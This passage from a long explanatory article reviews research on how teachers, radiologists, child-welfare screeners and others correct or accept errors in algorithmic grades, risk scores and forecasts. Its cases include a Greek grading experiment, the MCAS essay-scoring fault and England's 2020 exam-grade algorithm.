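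The public plan for the experiment does not mention direction either. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, registered a trial with 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label. They planned to measure how close teachers' marks came to the first grader's mark. They may have specified the harsh and lenient versions in information the registry keeps private. Still, the finding would be more convincing if another team publicly predicted it and then confirmed it.

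If the finding holds, the pupils most at risk are those whose school uses software that marks too low. Whether software does so will vary between products and tasks. ChatGPT marked more harshly than expert raters in the ETS study that Schwartz described. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac, 2025) found that two OpenAI models tended to mark 70 university exams more generously than the human graders did when the models had no template answers.

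### Younger and more confident teachers

For harsh marks, the algorithm label increased the gap by 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 among humanities teachers, and 0.49 among those who rated their own technological literacy highly. The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and maths teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower. It did not vary significantly with teaching experience.

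In Monash University's press release, Megalokonomou suggests that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. The experiment doesn't establish this, because an effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when the true effects are the same, especially when the groups are subsets of a sample of 677 teachers. Goulas and colleagues note that the confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including the one by age, and advise caution about differences between groups.

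These figures also measure how much the label changed a group's marks, not how much of the error the group left in place. Younger teachers could be more influenced by the word "algorithm" and still correct more of the error than older teachers do. The division by technological literacy is also imprecise. The median teacher chose 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, so the lower-rated group probably included many people who were comfortable with technology.

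### What the teachers thought of the algorithm

After entering a mark, the teachers rated its source on ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the label's effect passed through each rating. The calculation multiplies two numbers:

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is how much the algorithm label changes the rating, and *b* is how much the gap grows when the rating rises by one point. For harsh marks, the indirect effect was 0.218 through perceived ability and 0.143 through perceived responsibility, or about 73% and 47% of the total effect of 0.300. The shares add up to 120% because the ratings overlap and each share comes from a separate estimate.

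The ability figure is harder to make sense of. The paper's explanation is that teachers associated the algorithm label with greater competence, so they left more of the harsh mark in place. But it also reports that teachers rated human graders as more able than algorithms in both versions. If the algorithm label lowered the ability rating, *a* is negative, and the indirect effect can be positive only if *b* is also negative. That would mean teachers who thought the grader more able corrected more of its error, which is the opposite of the paper's explanation.

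The paper offers a partial explanation, which is that algorithms were at a smaller disadvantage on ability when the mark was harsh than when it was lenient, perhaps because teachers took harshness as evidence of competence. But the algorithms were still at a disadvantage, so the signs still don't fit. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) contains the same tension. Megalokonomou told Dolan that teachers rated AI as less competent than a colleague, yet Dolan also writes that they saw the harsh algorithm as highly able.

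The order of the questions also makes the mediation results harder to interpret. The researchers asked for the mark first so that questions about fairness and competence would not affect it. But a teacher who has just left a 5 alone has a reason to say that whoever gave it was competent, so her rating may justify her decision rather than explain it. Goulas and colleagues call the mediation results suggestive, and the experiment is much better evidence that the label changed harsh marks than of why it did.

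### Correcting an error and finding one

The teachers had a list of which answers were right, so they only had to count the correct ones and notice that the mark of 5 out of 10 didn't match their count. The experiment therefore measures whether teachers are willing to correct an error that is easy to see, and it offers little evidence on whether they could find one in an unmarked essay. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge this near the end of the paper, although they write in their summary that they tested whether experts could detect errors.

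No AI produced the marks that the teachers saw. The researchers gave exercises to ChatGPT-4o to check that their invented mistakes resembled real ones, but they always set the suggested mark themselves, at 5. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the label, since both groups saw the same mistake. However, the teachers had no experience of the "algorithm" being right or wrong, and saw no explanation or confidence score of the kind that real marking software might provide.

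Whether teachers would do better or worse in real marking is unclear. They would have to find the error themselves, often late in the evening and with 149 other essays to check. But the mark would affect a pupil they knew, while nothing depended on the answer in a seven-minute survey. For subtle errors, teachers would probably do worse than in Greece, because they might not notice them.

### Experiments that include correct advice

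Every suggested mark in the Greek experiment was wrong, so it could not show how often teachers change a correct one. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) examines both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. Participants judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately, with advice from a real language model. The model was right up to 88% of the time, more often than people working with or without its advice. Novices became more accurate overall because they trusted advice that was usually right, but they also relied on it too much when it was wrong. Experienced tutors often overrode correct advice.

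At 88% accuracy, there are about seven correct judgements for every wrong one. To improve on that accuracy, reviewers would have to be more than seven times as likely to change a wrong judgement as a correct one (see the first section), and these reviewers fell short of that ratio. Written explanations from the model made people rely on it more, which helps only when the model is right. Judging a tutor's praise is a much narrower task than marking an essay, but the result suggests that experienced reviewers do not always improve the output.

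*Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) found that expert graders' scores agreed more closely with reference scores when the graders had an AI's help. The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Expert graders scored 0.71 on their own and 0.77 with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 0.73.

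The experts may have achieved this without spotting the AI's mistakes. If a teacher would give an essay 12, the AI suggests 16 and the right mark is 14, averaging the two gives the right mark even though nobody has found an error. When two markers make independent errors of similar size, the average of their marks has about half the error variance of either mark alone. Anchoring on the AI's score can therefore improve marks when the AI is about as good as the teacher. The experts also saw how confident the AI was in each score, and rated this information 4.8 out of 5 for helpfulness, slightly higher than the scores themselves.

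A teacher's knowledge of the pupil can also affect the check. In *Confirmation bias and trust*, Nazaretsky and colleagues studied the attitudes of science teachers who had used several types of AI tool. The teachers were reluctant to accept recommendations that contradicted what they already knew about their students. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. The teachers in the Greek experiment did not know the pupil, so they had no such belief.

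In a real classroom, a teacher would probably recheck an unfairly low mark for a pupil she considers strong. She might accept the same mark for a pupil she considers weak, and might even lower a good mark that this pupil had earned. Review would then work best for children who already have a good reputation. This is an inference from teachers' attitudes, since the study did not measure how they corrected marks.

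Two trials could settle some of these questions, but neither registration lists results. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to recruit 1,500 teachers. One group would see no suggested grade, a second would see an AI grade, and a third would see the same grade with some context and a one-sentence reason. Some suggestions would be accurate and others wrong, so the trial could measure how often teachers catch wrong grades and how often they override accurate ones. Comparison with the group that sees no suggestion would show how much of the remaining error comes from anchoring on the AI grade.

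*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a larger planned trial in which 3,000 teachers would mark real handwritten work. A third would have no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot, and the rest an assistant that gave either fair or harsh guidance. The researchers would also change the name on the work to test whether AI reduces or increases bias between pupils. The trial was scheduled to end on 10 July 2026.

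### AI marks in real classrooms

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, studied 19 teachers in Washington State who tried the Colleague AI platform with their own classes. Their students submitted 936 pieces of work, and the AI scored most of them. The teachers often liked the written comments but distrusted the scores, and they did not treat the output as final.

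A marine biology teacher found that the AI tool had scored some students out of 20 and others out of 10, although the assessment was worth 10 points. An engineering teacher complained that it took off points for things that were not in the mark scheme. Of the 13 teachers who returned surveys, 18% described the feedback as incorrect or misleading, and another 24% found it vague or unhelpful.

A score out of the wrong total is easy to spot, but 11 out of 20 looks normal even when the essay deserved 15. The pilot gives no count of how many errors of the second kind the teachers caught. Tian and colleagues relied on platform logs and teachers' own accounts, and the participants were volunteers. A teacher can honestly say that she makes the final decision and still leave many wrong marks in place, as the teachers in Greece did.

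One English teacher's students asked whether their grades were accurate because the comments were so positive and the scores so low. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) describes students asking similar questions and teachers keeping final authority over grades. It may draw on the same pilot, so it may not be independent confirmation.

### Wrongly scored essays in Massachusetts

In 2025, a Massachusetts teacher noticed serious errors in the computer scoring of essays from the state's annual tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), without any list of right and wrong answers. A technical fault had led to wrong scores on roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

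The state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE) said this affected an average of one or two students' scores in each of 145 districts. But 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district. Many of the corrections may not have changed a student's overall result, but the department didn't explain the discrepancy in its reported statement.

The teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell saw that some scores didn't match the students' essays and told the principal and district leaders in mid-July. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, described three of the essays. Two scores were off by one and two points, and the third essay, which she gave a six out of seven, had received a zero. The state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department said the problem was resolved in early August.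 Families usually get the full reports in the autumn, so the correction probably came in time for most of them.

Boston.com reported that people also score 10% of the essays. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, that figure applies only to grades 3 to 8, and every grade 10 essay gets one score from a computer and one from a person. Under the state's scoring scales, only essays in grades 3 to 5 are scored out of seven, so the essay with the zero came from the grades in which nine out of ten essays have no human scorer.

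If all 1,400 essays came from grades 3 to 8, a random 10% check would have included about 140 of them. Yet the department said it learned of the fault during the period when districts can report problems with preliminary results. The human scorers may have taken the differences between their scores and the AI's for ordinary disagreement, or the fault may not have affected the essays they checked.

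The Lowell teacher had some advantages over the teachers in Greece. The essays were from the teacher's own school, and a zero for good work is much easier to notice than a 5 that should be an 8. If every affected essay had been off by one point, the fault might never have been discovered. The case does not provide a detection rate, because nobody has reported how many other teachers missed wrong scores they looked at.

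A rough comparison comes from Texas, where the Dallas school district asked for thousands of state tests to be rescored and about one-third of the scores went up, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. The district presumably chose tests whose scores looked too low, so one-third is not the error rate for all tests, and the figure doesn't show how many scores were too high.

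Crocker-Roberge thought that one human check for every ten essays might not be enough when the results matter so much. Massachusetts plans to remove essays from the tests for grades 3 to 5 starting in 2027, according to Massachusetts DESE's *MCAS Grades 3–8 English Language Arts (ELA) Assessment Anticipated New Test Designs*. Students will write shorter answers instead, and DESE has been evaluating whether a computer can score those too.

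## How other staff respond to wrong advice from a machine

Reviewers in other jobs don't all behave like the Greek teachers, who left roughly half to two-thirds of the error in a wrong mark. When a software fault distorted the risk scores of families reported to a child-welfare hotline, staff often went against the scores. Radiologists gave an AI system less weight than its accuracy deserved. People who checked figures online caught most simple errors but accepted most errors that took some understanding to recognise. None of these reviewers worked in a school, but the child-welfare staff are the closest to a safeguarding lead or school counsellor because they also have to decide quickly whether a child may be in danger.

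### Why the studies seem to disagree

Studies disagree about automation bias partly because their participants differ. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and asked them for judgements in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In all four studies that found no automation bias, experts did tasks that resembled their own work. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly.

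This can't be the whole explanation, because the Greek teachers were experts at marking. Paying for accuracy doesn't seem to help much either. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) offered half of their 2,784 participants a bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only £0.75, so a larger one might have worked.

The studies also differ in how good the machine's advice is, which affects what counts as a mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of how likely each abnormality was. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, and the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists'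 estimates about 18% closer to them but did not improve accuracy on average. Financial incentives made no significant difference here either.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of information:

new log-odds = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × own log-odds

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the abnormality is present. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its output would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the correct weights *b* and *d* are both 1. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88.

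Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance of an abnormality, and the AI's output is four times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. Her estimate would rise to 63% with the correct weights, but to only about 40% with the estimated weights. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

The same habit can look like automation bias in one experiment and automation neglect in another. A reviewer who always moves part of the way towards the machine's answer will move too far when the machine is wrong and not far enough when it is right. Every suggested mark in the Greek experiment was wrong, so any movement towards it made the teacher's mark worse. The radiologists' AI was more accurate than most of them were, so they lost accuracy by resisting it. A school can't use either result to tell whether its teachers trust AI too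 much unless it knows how good its AI is.

The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at. Teachers could easily make the same mistake. If an English teacher and a language model both give a high mark to a fluent but empty essay, their agreement is little evidence that the mark is right. Averaging their two marks works well when their errors are independent, but here it would remove less of the error.

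AI help made the radiologists more accurate when the AI's estimated probability of an abnormality was close to zero, and less accurate when its estimates were in the uncertain middle range. The radiologists could see these probabilities, but a teacher who sees only a suggested mark of 11 can't tell how certain that estimate is.

### Independent evidence

The best evidence that staff can resist wrong advice comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. A fault caused the tool to miscalculate some inputs, often by counting a family's history as zero. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners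 saw with the scores they should have seen, using a dataset of 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

The screeners' decisions followed the correct scores, which they never saw, more closely than the scores on their screens. When a family should have had one of the highest scores, screeners were about as likely to investigate if the tool showed a low score as if it showed a high one.

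They had heard the call, which the tool did not use, and they could check the county's records for the family's correct history, which the faulty score left out. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without it.

The screeners may not have noticed any errors. Someone who decided mainly from the call and the records would investigate a high-risk family whatever the score, and the data would look much the same as if they had noticed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which suggests that they didn't detect it. This hardly matters for the individual child, since the decision was right either way, but the organisation could have fixed the tool sooner if somebody had reported the fault.

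The screeners did take the tool into account, however. After they started using it, they investigated more of the families with the highest scores and fewer of those with low or moderate ones. The study has no group of screeners who handled the same calls without a score, so it can't show how much the wrong scores influenced the screeners who saw them.

A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that staff can use a score without automatically following it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool with child-protection teams in another US county. For randomly selected reported families, the teams could consult a score for a child's risk of entering foster care, and they were free to disregard it. They consulted it in at least 73% of decisions about these families. Children in these families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control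 group, although the teams investigated about the same overall share of families in both groups.

The teams didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to things it did not capture, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone, but no group in the trial left the decision entirely to the algorithm. The trial measured the benefit of an informative score and didn't test how the teams would respond to a faulty one.

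Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. Giving them the AI's estimates did not reduce it significantly.

A safeguarding lead who knows the boy and can open his records is in a similar position to the screeners. The lead may have less to go on at first, because the alert contains only one typed sentence, while a screener hears a caller describe what happened. Teachers who have marked for years without AI have the same kind of experience as the screeners, but a new teacher who has always seen a suggested mark first may never develop it. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same question about screeners who start after a tool is in place.

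### The effort of making a correction

Independent evidence is useful only if the reviewer acts on it. Beck and colleagues tested what happens when a correction takes more effort. Participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, with the relevant table on the same screen. No AI produced the figures, and the researchers wrote the errors, modelling them on mistakes that language models make.

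Half the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and the other half only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type a correction accepted more of the wrong figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this result as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI when doing so takes extra effort.

That is accurate but incomplete, because participants who had to type a correction also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and a statistical analysis showed no effect on accuracy after adjusting for other differences between participants. The extra effort seems to have discouraged both good and bad corrections.

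This might even help where an AI makes few mistakes. Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on seven figures, four of which were wrong. If only 5% of suggested marks were wrong, reducing false overrides would matter much more. It is unknown whether people would behave the same way with so few errors. The trade-off would be a bad one in safeguarding, where a missed error can do far more harm than an unnecessary correction.

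Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County overrode their risk-scoring tool even when doing so took extra work. The tool labelled the highest-risk families as "mandatory" investigations, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to leave one of them alone. The screeners still investigated only 66% of the families with this label, and 57% of those given it by mistake. The extra work may have deterred them less than it deterred people paid £1.95 to check emissions tables because the screeners were trained staff making decisions about real children. The nine-point difference between the two investigation rates is modest, though. More than half of the wrongly labelled families were still investigated, and some of them may have needed it for reasons the score didn't capture.

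In a school, the work of overruling a machine depends on the output. Changing "nine days" to "two days" in a letter takes a few seconds once a tutor has checked the register. Changing a mark from 11 to 15 may mean rewriting a paragraph that explains why the essay deserved 11. With a safeguarding alert, accepting the warning usually takes more work than dismissing it, because somebody has to speak to the pupil and perhaps phone his parents. A tired safeguarding lead might therefore be tempted to dismiss alerts, even though a teacher in the same state is tempted to approve the machine's marks.

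Some errors also take more effort to find. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82% of typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. In one table, the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to people who didn't know the rules, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

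Checking a letter against the register is like the easy comparisons, while checking an essay mark against a mark scheme is like the hard ones. Teachers understand mark schemes much better than the public understands emissions accounting, so 31% is probably too pessimistic for them. A head of department who asked staff to practise on marks entered out of the wrong total would learn little about how well they catch marks that are merely too low.

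### Early experience of the tool and attitudes to AI

Beck and colleagues tested whether people's first encounters with a tool shape how closely they check it later. They made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, which had no meaningful effect on how participants handled the next seven.

Earlier research suggests the opposite. Beck and colleagues cite work in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. In other studies they cite, people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperformed humans overall. Working through three emissions tables also gives people little experience of a system. A teacher might use a marking tool for a whole term before it makes a serious mistake, and by then she may have stopped checking for one. None of these studies followed professionals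 for that long, so the evidence for this condition is weaker than the evidence for the effort of making a correction.

Participants' general attitudes to AI mattered more than the first three figures. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of them about these attitudes a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. This fits the Greek experiment, where the algorithm label had more effect on teachers who were confident with technology. But the study did not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain why they were more accurate.

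A distrustful person has an advantage when most of the advice is bad, and more than half of the figures that counted were wrong. The results therefore don't justify choosing sceptics as reviewers in schools. The table compares two invented reviewers. The sceptic rejects 75% of wrong figures and 25% of correct ones, and the truster rejects 60% of wrong figures and 15% of correct ones.

| Share of figures that are wrong | Sceptic's accuracy | Truster's accuracy |
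|---|---|---|
| Four in seven | 75% | 71% |
| One in twenty | 75% | 84% |

The sceptic does better when most figures are wrong but clearly worse when few are. A school would need to know its software's error rate to decide which colleague should check the marks.

### Whether the score is too high or too low

The child-welfare screeners were much better at resisting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others, whether the displayed score was correct or too high. They clearly resisted scores that were too high only in the top range, where they were less likely to investigate families whose score should have been lower.

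The investigations suggest that the screeners were right to worry. Among investigated families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, more than half of the cases led to child-welfare services, compared with 15% for other families in the same range.

Fear of missing a child in danger is one plausible explanation, since an unnecessary visit is upsetting but a missed case can end in a death. Scores that were too low may also have been easier to catch. If the tool reads a family's history as zero, a screener who opens the records will see the history that should have raised the score. When a score is too high, the evidence against it may be that something is missing from the records, which is harder to notice.

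Other professionals accept different kinds of error. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. The judges tended to accept recommendations that were too light for violent offences and discount those that were too heavy. The Greek teachers also ended up further from the fair mark when the suggestion was too generous. Reviewers in all three settings seem to resist the kind of error they would least like to make themselves, although none of these studies tested this directly.

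This probably applies best to safeguarding, because safeguarding leads share the screeners' fears. A lead would probably question a low-risk rating next to the boy's sentence about wanting to die, but may be less likely to question a high rating for a boy who was quoting a play. With marks and forecasts, it is harder to guess whether teachers would more readily question results that are too low or too high, since some worry more about discouraging a pupil and others about giving false hope.

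### Beliefs about the person's group

A reviewer may also be more likely to believe a machine when it confirms a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the same teachers. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

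In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow advice that predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence. Whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm made no significant difference.

The participants in these two experiments were members of the public. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find selective adherence in a third experiment, with civil servants. They ran it shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from minority backgrounds, of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold for officials elsewhere, or for Dutch officials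 once the memory fades.

Evidence from real decisions is also mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research finding that Kentucky judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, the tool slightly reduced the share of Black children whom screeners investigated and slightly increased the share of white children. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no sign that screeners followed the scores differently by race in a way that would widen existing disparities, or that they treated poorer neighbourhoods differently.

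Grimon and Mills found that teams with the tool investigated fewer Black children with low risk scores, without a detectable rise in harm. But only 4% of the children in their trial were Black, so they urge caution about that result.

This evidence doesn't rule out selective adherence in schools. Teachers know pupils as individuals, which might weaken stereotypes, but stereotypes could also strengthen the confirmation bias discussed in the previous section. A teacher could then have a good overall detection rate but leave errors that affect one group of pupils uncorrected.

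### Who will be blamed

*Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and take in more information, which reduces automation bias. People can also shift responsibility for an outcome onto an automated system, which makes them less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts.

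None of the experiments above varied who would take the blame, so the evidence that accountability affects school staff is indirect. The screeners in Allegheny County could be held responsible for their decisions, and they often went against the tool. But they could also draw on the call, the records and years of practice, and the study can't separate the effect of accountability from the effects of these.

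Accountability may not always make people check more carefully, because its effect depends on which decisions get them into trouble. A screener who overruled a "mandatory" label would have struggled to explain herself if the child was later hurt. One who followed a wrong label would have caused an unnecessary investigation, but could say that she had done what the tool recommended. Needing a supervisor's approval helped the screener because she did not have to take the risk of overruling the tool alone.

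A safeguarding lead is in much the same position. A missed disclosure could lead to an inquiry into why the lead dismissed the alert, while a pointless conversation with a boy about *Romeo and Juliet* would probably, at worst, annoy a parent. The lead therefore has good reason to follow up doubtful alerts, as long as there is time.

The English teacher has less reason to disagree with the software. If she approves the 11, she will probably never hear about it again, even though the essay deserved 15. If she changes it to 15, a head of department may ask her to explain why her marks differ from everyone else's.

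## Checking predicted grades and risk scores

A teacher who changes an essay's mark from 11 to 15 can defend the change by pointing to the essay. But a head of sixth form who raises a girl's chemistry forecast from C to B in November is replacing the program's guess with her own, and teachers' guesses about A-level grades are usually too high. She can still improve the forecast if she knows something important that the program had no data on, but this probably happens less often than it seems.

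### Why the result doesn't settle it

A pupil's grade in August is weak evidence of whether her forecast in November was good. If she had a 60% chance of a C and a 30% chance of a B, C was the best forecast, even if she went on to get a B. A school can judge forecasts only over many pupils, and those pupils have left by the time their results are known.

Extra teaching can also make a program look less accurate than it is. Suppose it flags 100 pupils as likely to fail maths, and 40 of them would fail without help. The school gives all 100 extra lessons, and 15 of the 40 pass as a result. Only 25 pupils fail, so 75% of the flags appear to be false, compared with 60% if there had been no lessons. More effective lessons would make the program look even worse, and a school that dropped it for this reason might drop the lessons too. A low forecast can also look more accurate than it was, for instance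 if it led a school to enter a boy for the Foundation tier, which limits the grade he can get.

### How accurate teachers' own predictions are

UCAS, the UK's university admissions service, defines a predicted grade as the one a school believes an applicant is "likely to achieve in positive circumstances". UCAS reports that only around 5% of 18-year-olds from England with three predicted A-levels beat their predictions in the 2023 admissions cycle.

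Applicants often miss their predicted grades by a wide margin. UCAS analysed 600,000 English applicants from 2010 to 2015 and found that just over half fell short by two or more grades, probably counted across all their subjects (Education Business, *Over half of university applicants miss predicted grades*, 2016). Accuracy doesn't seem to have improved since, as UCAS was still describing a "growing difference" between predictions and results in *Ucas pilot aims to improve accuracy of predicted grades* (Tes, 2025).

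This optimism is partly built into the definition. If a program forecasts the most likely grade and a teacher forecasts the grade for a good day, the teacher will tend to find the program too harsh even when both are right. If the head of sixth form changes a C to a B, she should know whether she is correcting an error or only switching to the more hopeful forecast. UCAS asks for the more hopeful forecast on university applications, but it is the wrong one to use when deciding who needs extra teaching.

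Suppose a program makes 100 forecasts, of which 60 are right, 20 are one grade too low and 20 are one grade too high. Raising a forecast by one grade removes a grade of error if it was too low and adds one otherwise. If the head raises 30 forecasts and chooses them no better than chance, she improves about six and makes about 24 worse. To do more good than harm, she has to be more than four times as likely to raise a forecast that is too low as one that isn't.

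Teachers overpredict grades by more for some groups than for others. UCAS found that among applicants in the 2019 cycle, those from Asian, Black and Other ethnic groups fell further below their predicted grades than White applicants did. At mixed schools, girls fell further below theirs than boys did. The exams or the pupils' circumstances might explain these gaps, so they don't show that teachers favoured these pupils. But a head can't assume that teachers' predictions are fair just because they are generous.

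Schools can at least find out how optimistic their own staff's predictions are. UCAS's *Predicted grades* says that, after a pilot of more than 1,100 schools and colleges, UCAS now publishes annual reports that let a school compare its past predictions with results, overall and by subject. A head who learned that her chemistry department usually predicted a grade too high would have a good reason not to change the C.

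### England's 2020 exam grades

In 2020, England ran the largest test so far of combining teachers' predictions with a statistical model. The government cancelled the summer's exams in March because of the pandemic. Teachers then gave each pupil, in each subject, the grade they thought the pupil would most likely have achieved and a place in a rank order. Ofqual wanted the ranking because research suggests that teachers rank pupils more accurately than they predict grades.

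The model predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject, and the ranking then determined who got them. For each grade, the core of the calculation was:

*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

*C* is the share of the school's earlier pupils who got that grade. *q* is the share of this year's pupils expected to get it, given their earlier results and the national pattern. *p* is the same figure for the school's earlier pupils. *r* is the share of this year's pupils whose earlier results were available.

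Suppose 10% of a school's chemistry pupils used to get an A, and everyone's earlier results are available. Based on national patterns, 15% of this year's group would be expected to get an A, compared with 12% of the earlier groups. The model adds the difference of 3 percentage points to the school's 10% and predicts 13%, which means two or three As in a class of 20. These go to the pupils ranked highest. A girl ranked eighth gets the grade the model assigns to that rank, even if her teacher was sure she deserved an A. If nobody at the school had ever got an A*, even a brilliant pupil could get one only if her year group as a whole had better earlier results than previous groups.

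Ofqual had a reason not to use the teachers' grades directly. They would have raised the share of A* grades at A-level from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%, according to the calculations in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a "good day". Some schools were also more optimistic than others, so pupils at cautious schools would have lost out.

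The teachers' grades counted for more in groups of fewer than 15 and were the main evidence for the smallest groups. Group size was based on the current entry and past data. Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades because they were the best evidence left when it thought no model could reliably predict results for so few pupils, not because teachers knew these pupils better. A pupil in a class of four could keep an optimistic grade that a similar pupil in a class of 24 would lose. This probably helped pupils at independent schools, which often have smaller classes.

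#### The missing check

In 2020 teachers judged the pupils first and the model then changed their grades, whereas people usually check a machine's output after it is produced. The head of each school or college had to sign off the grades and rankings that the school or college submitted. Ofqual tested the model on the previous year's data and looked for bias between groups. But its summary of the process describes no stage at which someone who knew a pupil could review and change the calculated grade before the pupil received it.

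The tests could not replace that check. Ofqual found that the model was accurate to within one grade for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. If a pupil deserved ABB and got BCC, all three grades would count as accurate by this measure, although she might lose her university place. Schools had probably not ranked their 2019 pupils in the same way, so a test on that year's data could not have fully measured teachers' ranking mistakes.

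When the A-level results came out on 13 August, the process had lowered almost 40% of teachers' grades in England, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Most of those fell by one grade, since Ofqual reported that 96.4% of calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's. After protests from pupils and schools, Ofqual gave way on 17 August, and each pupil got the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used broadly similar methods. Regulators had to abandon their algorithms because of "significant inconsistencies" in the results, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review of the use of models*.

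Taking the higher of two forecasts was the kindest solution in the circumstances, but it makes the forecasts less accurate on average. If both forecasts are right on average, with independent errors of typically about one grade either way, the higher one will be more than half a grade too high on average. The teachers' grades were already too high overall, and nobody can say which pupils they were too high for. Ofqual wrote that we will never know whether pupils who believed they would have done better in an exam were right.

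The same thing happens on a small scale if a head of sixth form raises forecasts that look too low but never lowers those that look too high. The school's predictions drift upwards even if each change seems reasonable.

The International Baccalaureate, which runs a diploma for schools around the world, also cancelled its exams in 2020. Its model used each pupil's coursework, marked by the organisation's own examiners, along with teachers' predictions and the school's past results. Many students still got grades well below their predictions, and in August the organisation raised some grades and lowered none. Somebody still needed to check surprising results before they were released, even though the model used each pupil's own work.

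### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. For each pupil in grades 6 to 9 (roughly ages 11 to 15), the system gave schools a score from 0 to 100 for the pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. Unlike the English model's results, its scores were only advisory, and school counsellors could decide whether to act on them.

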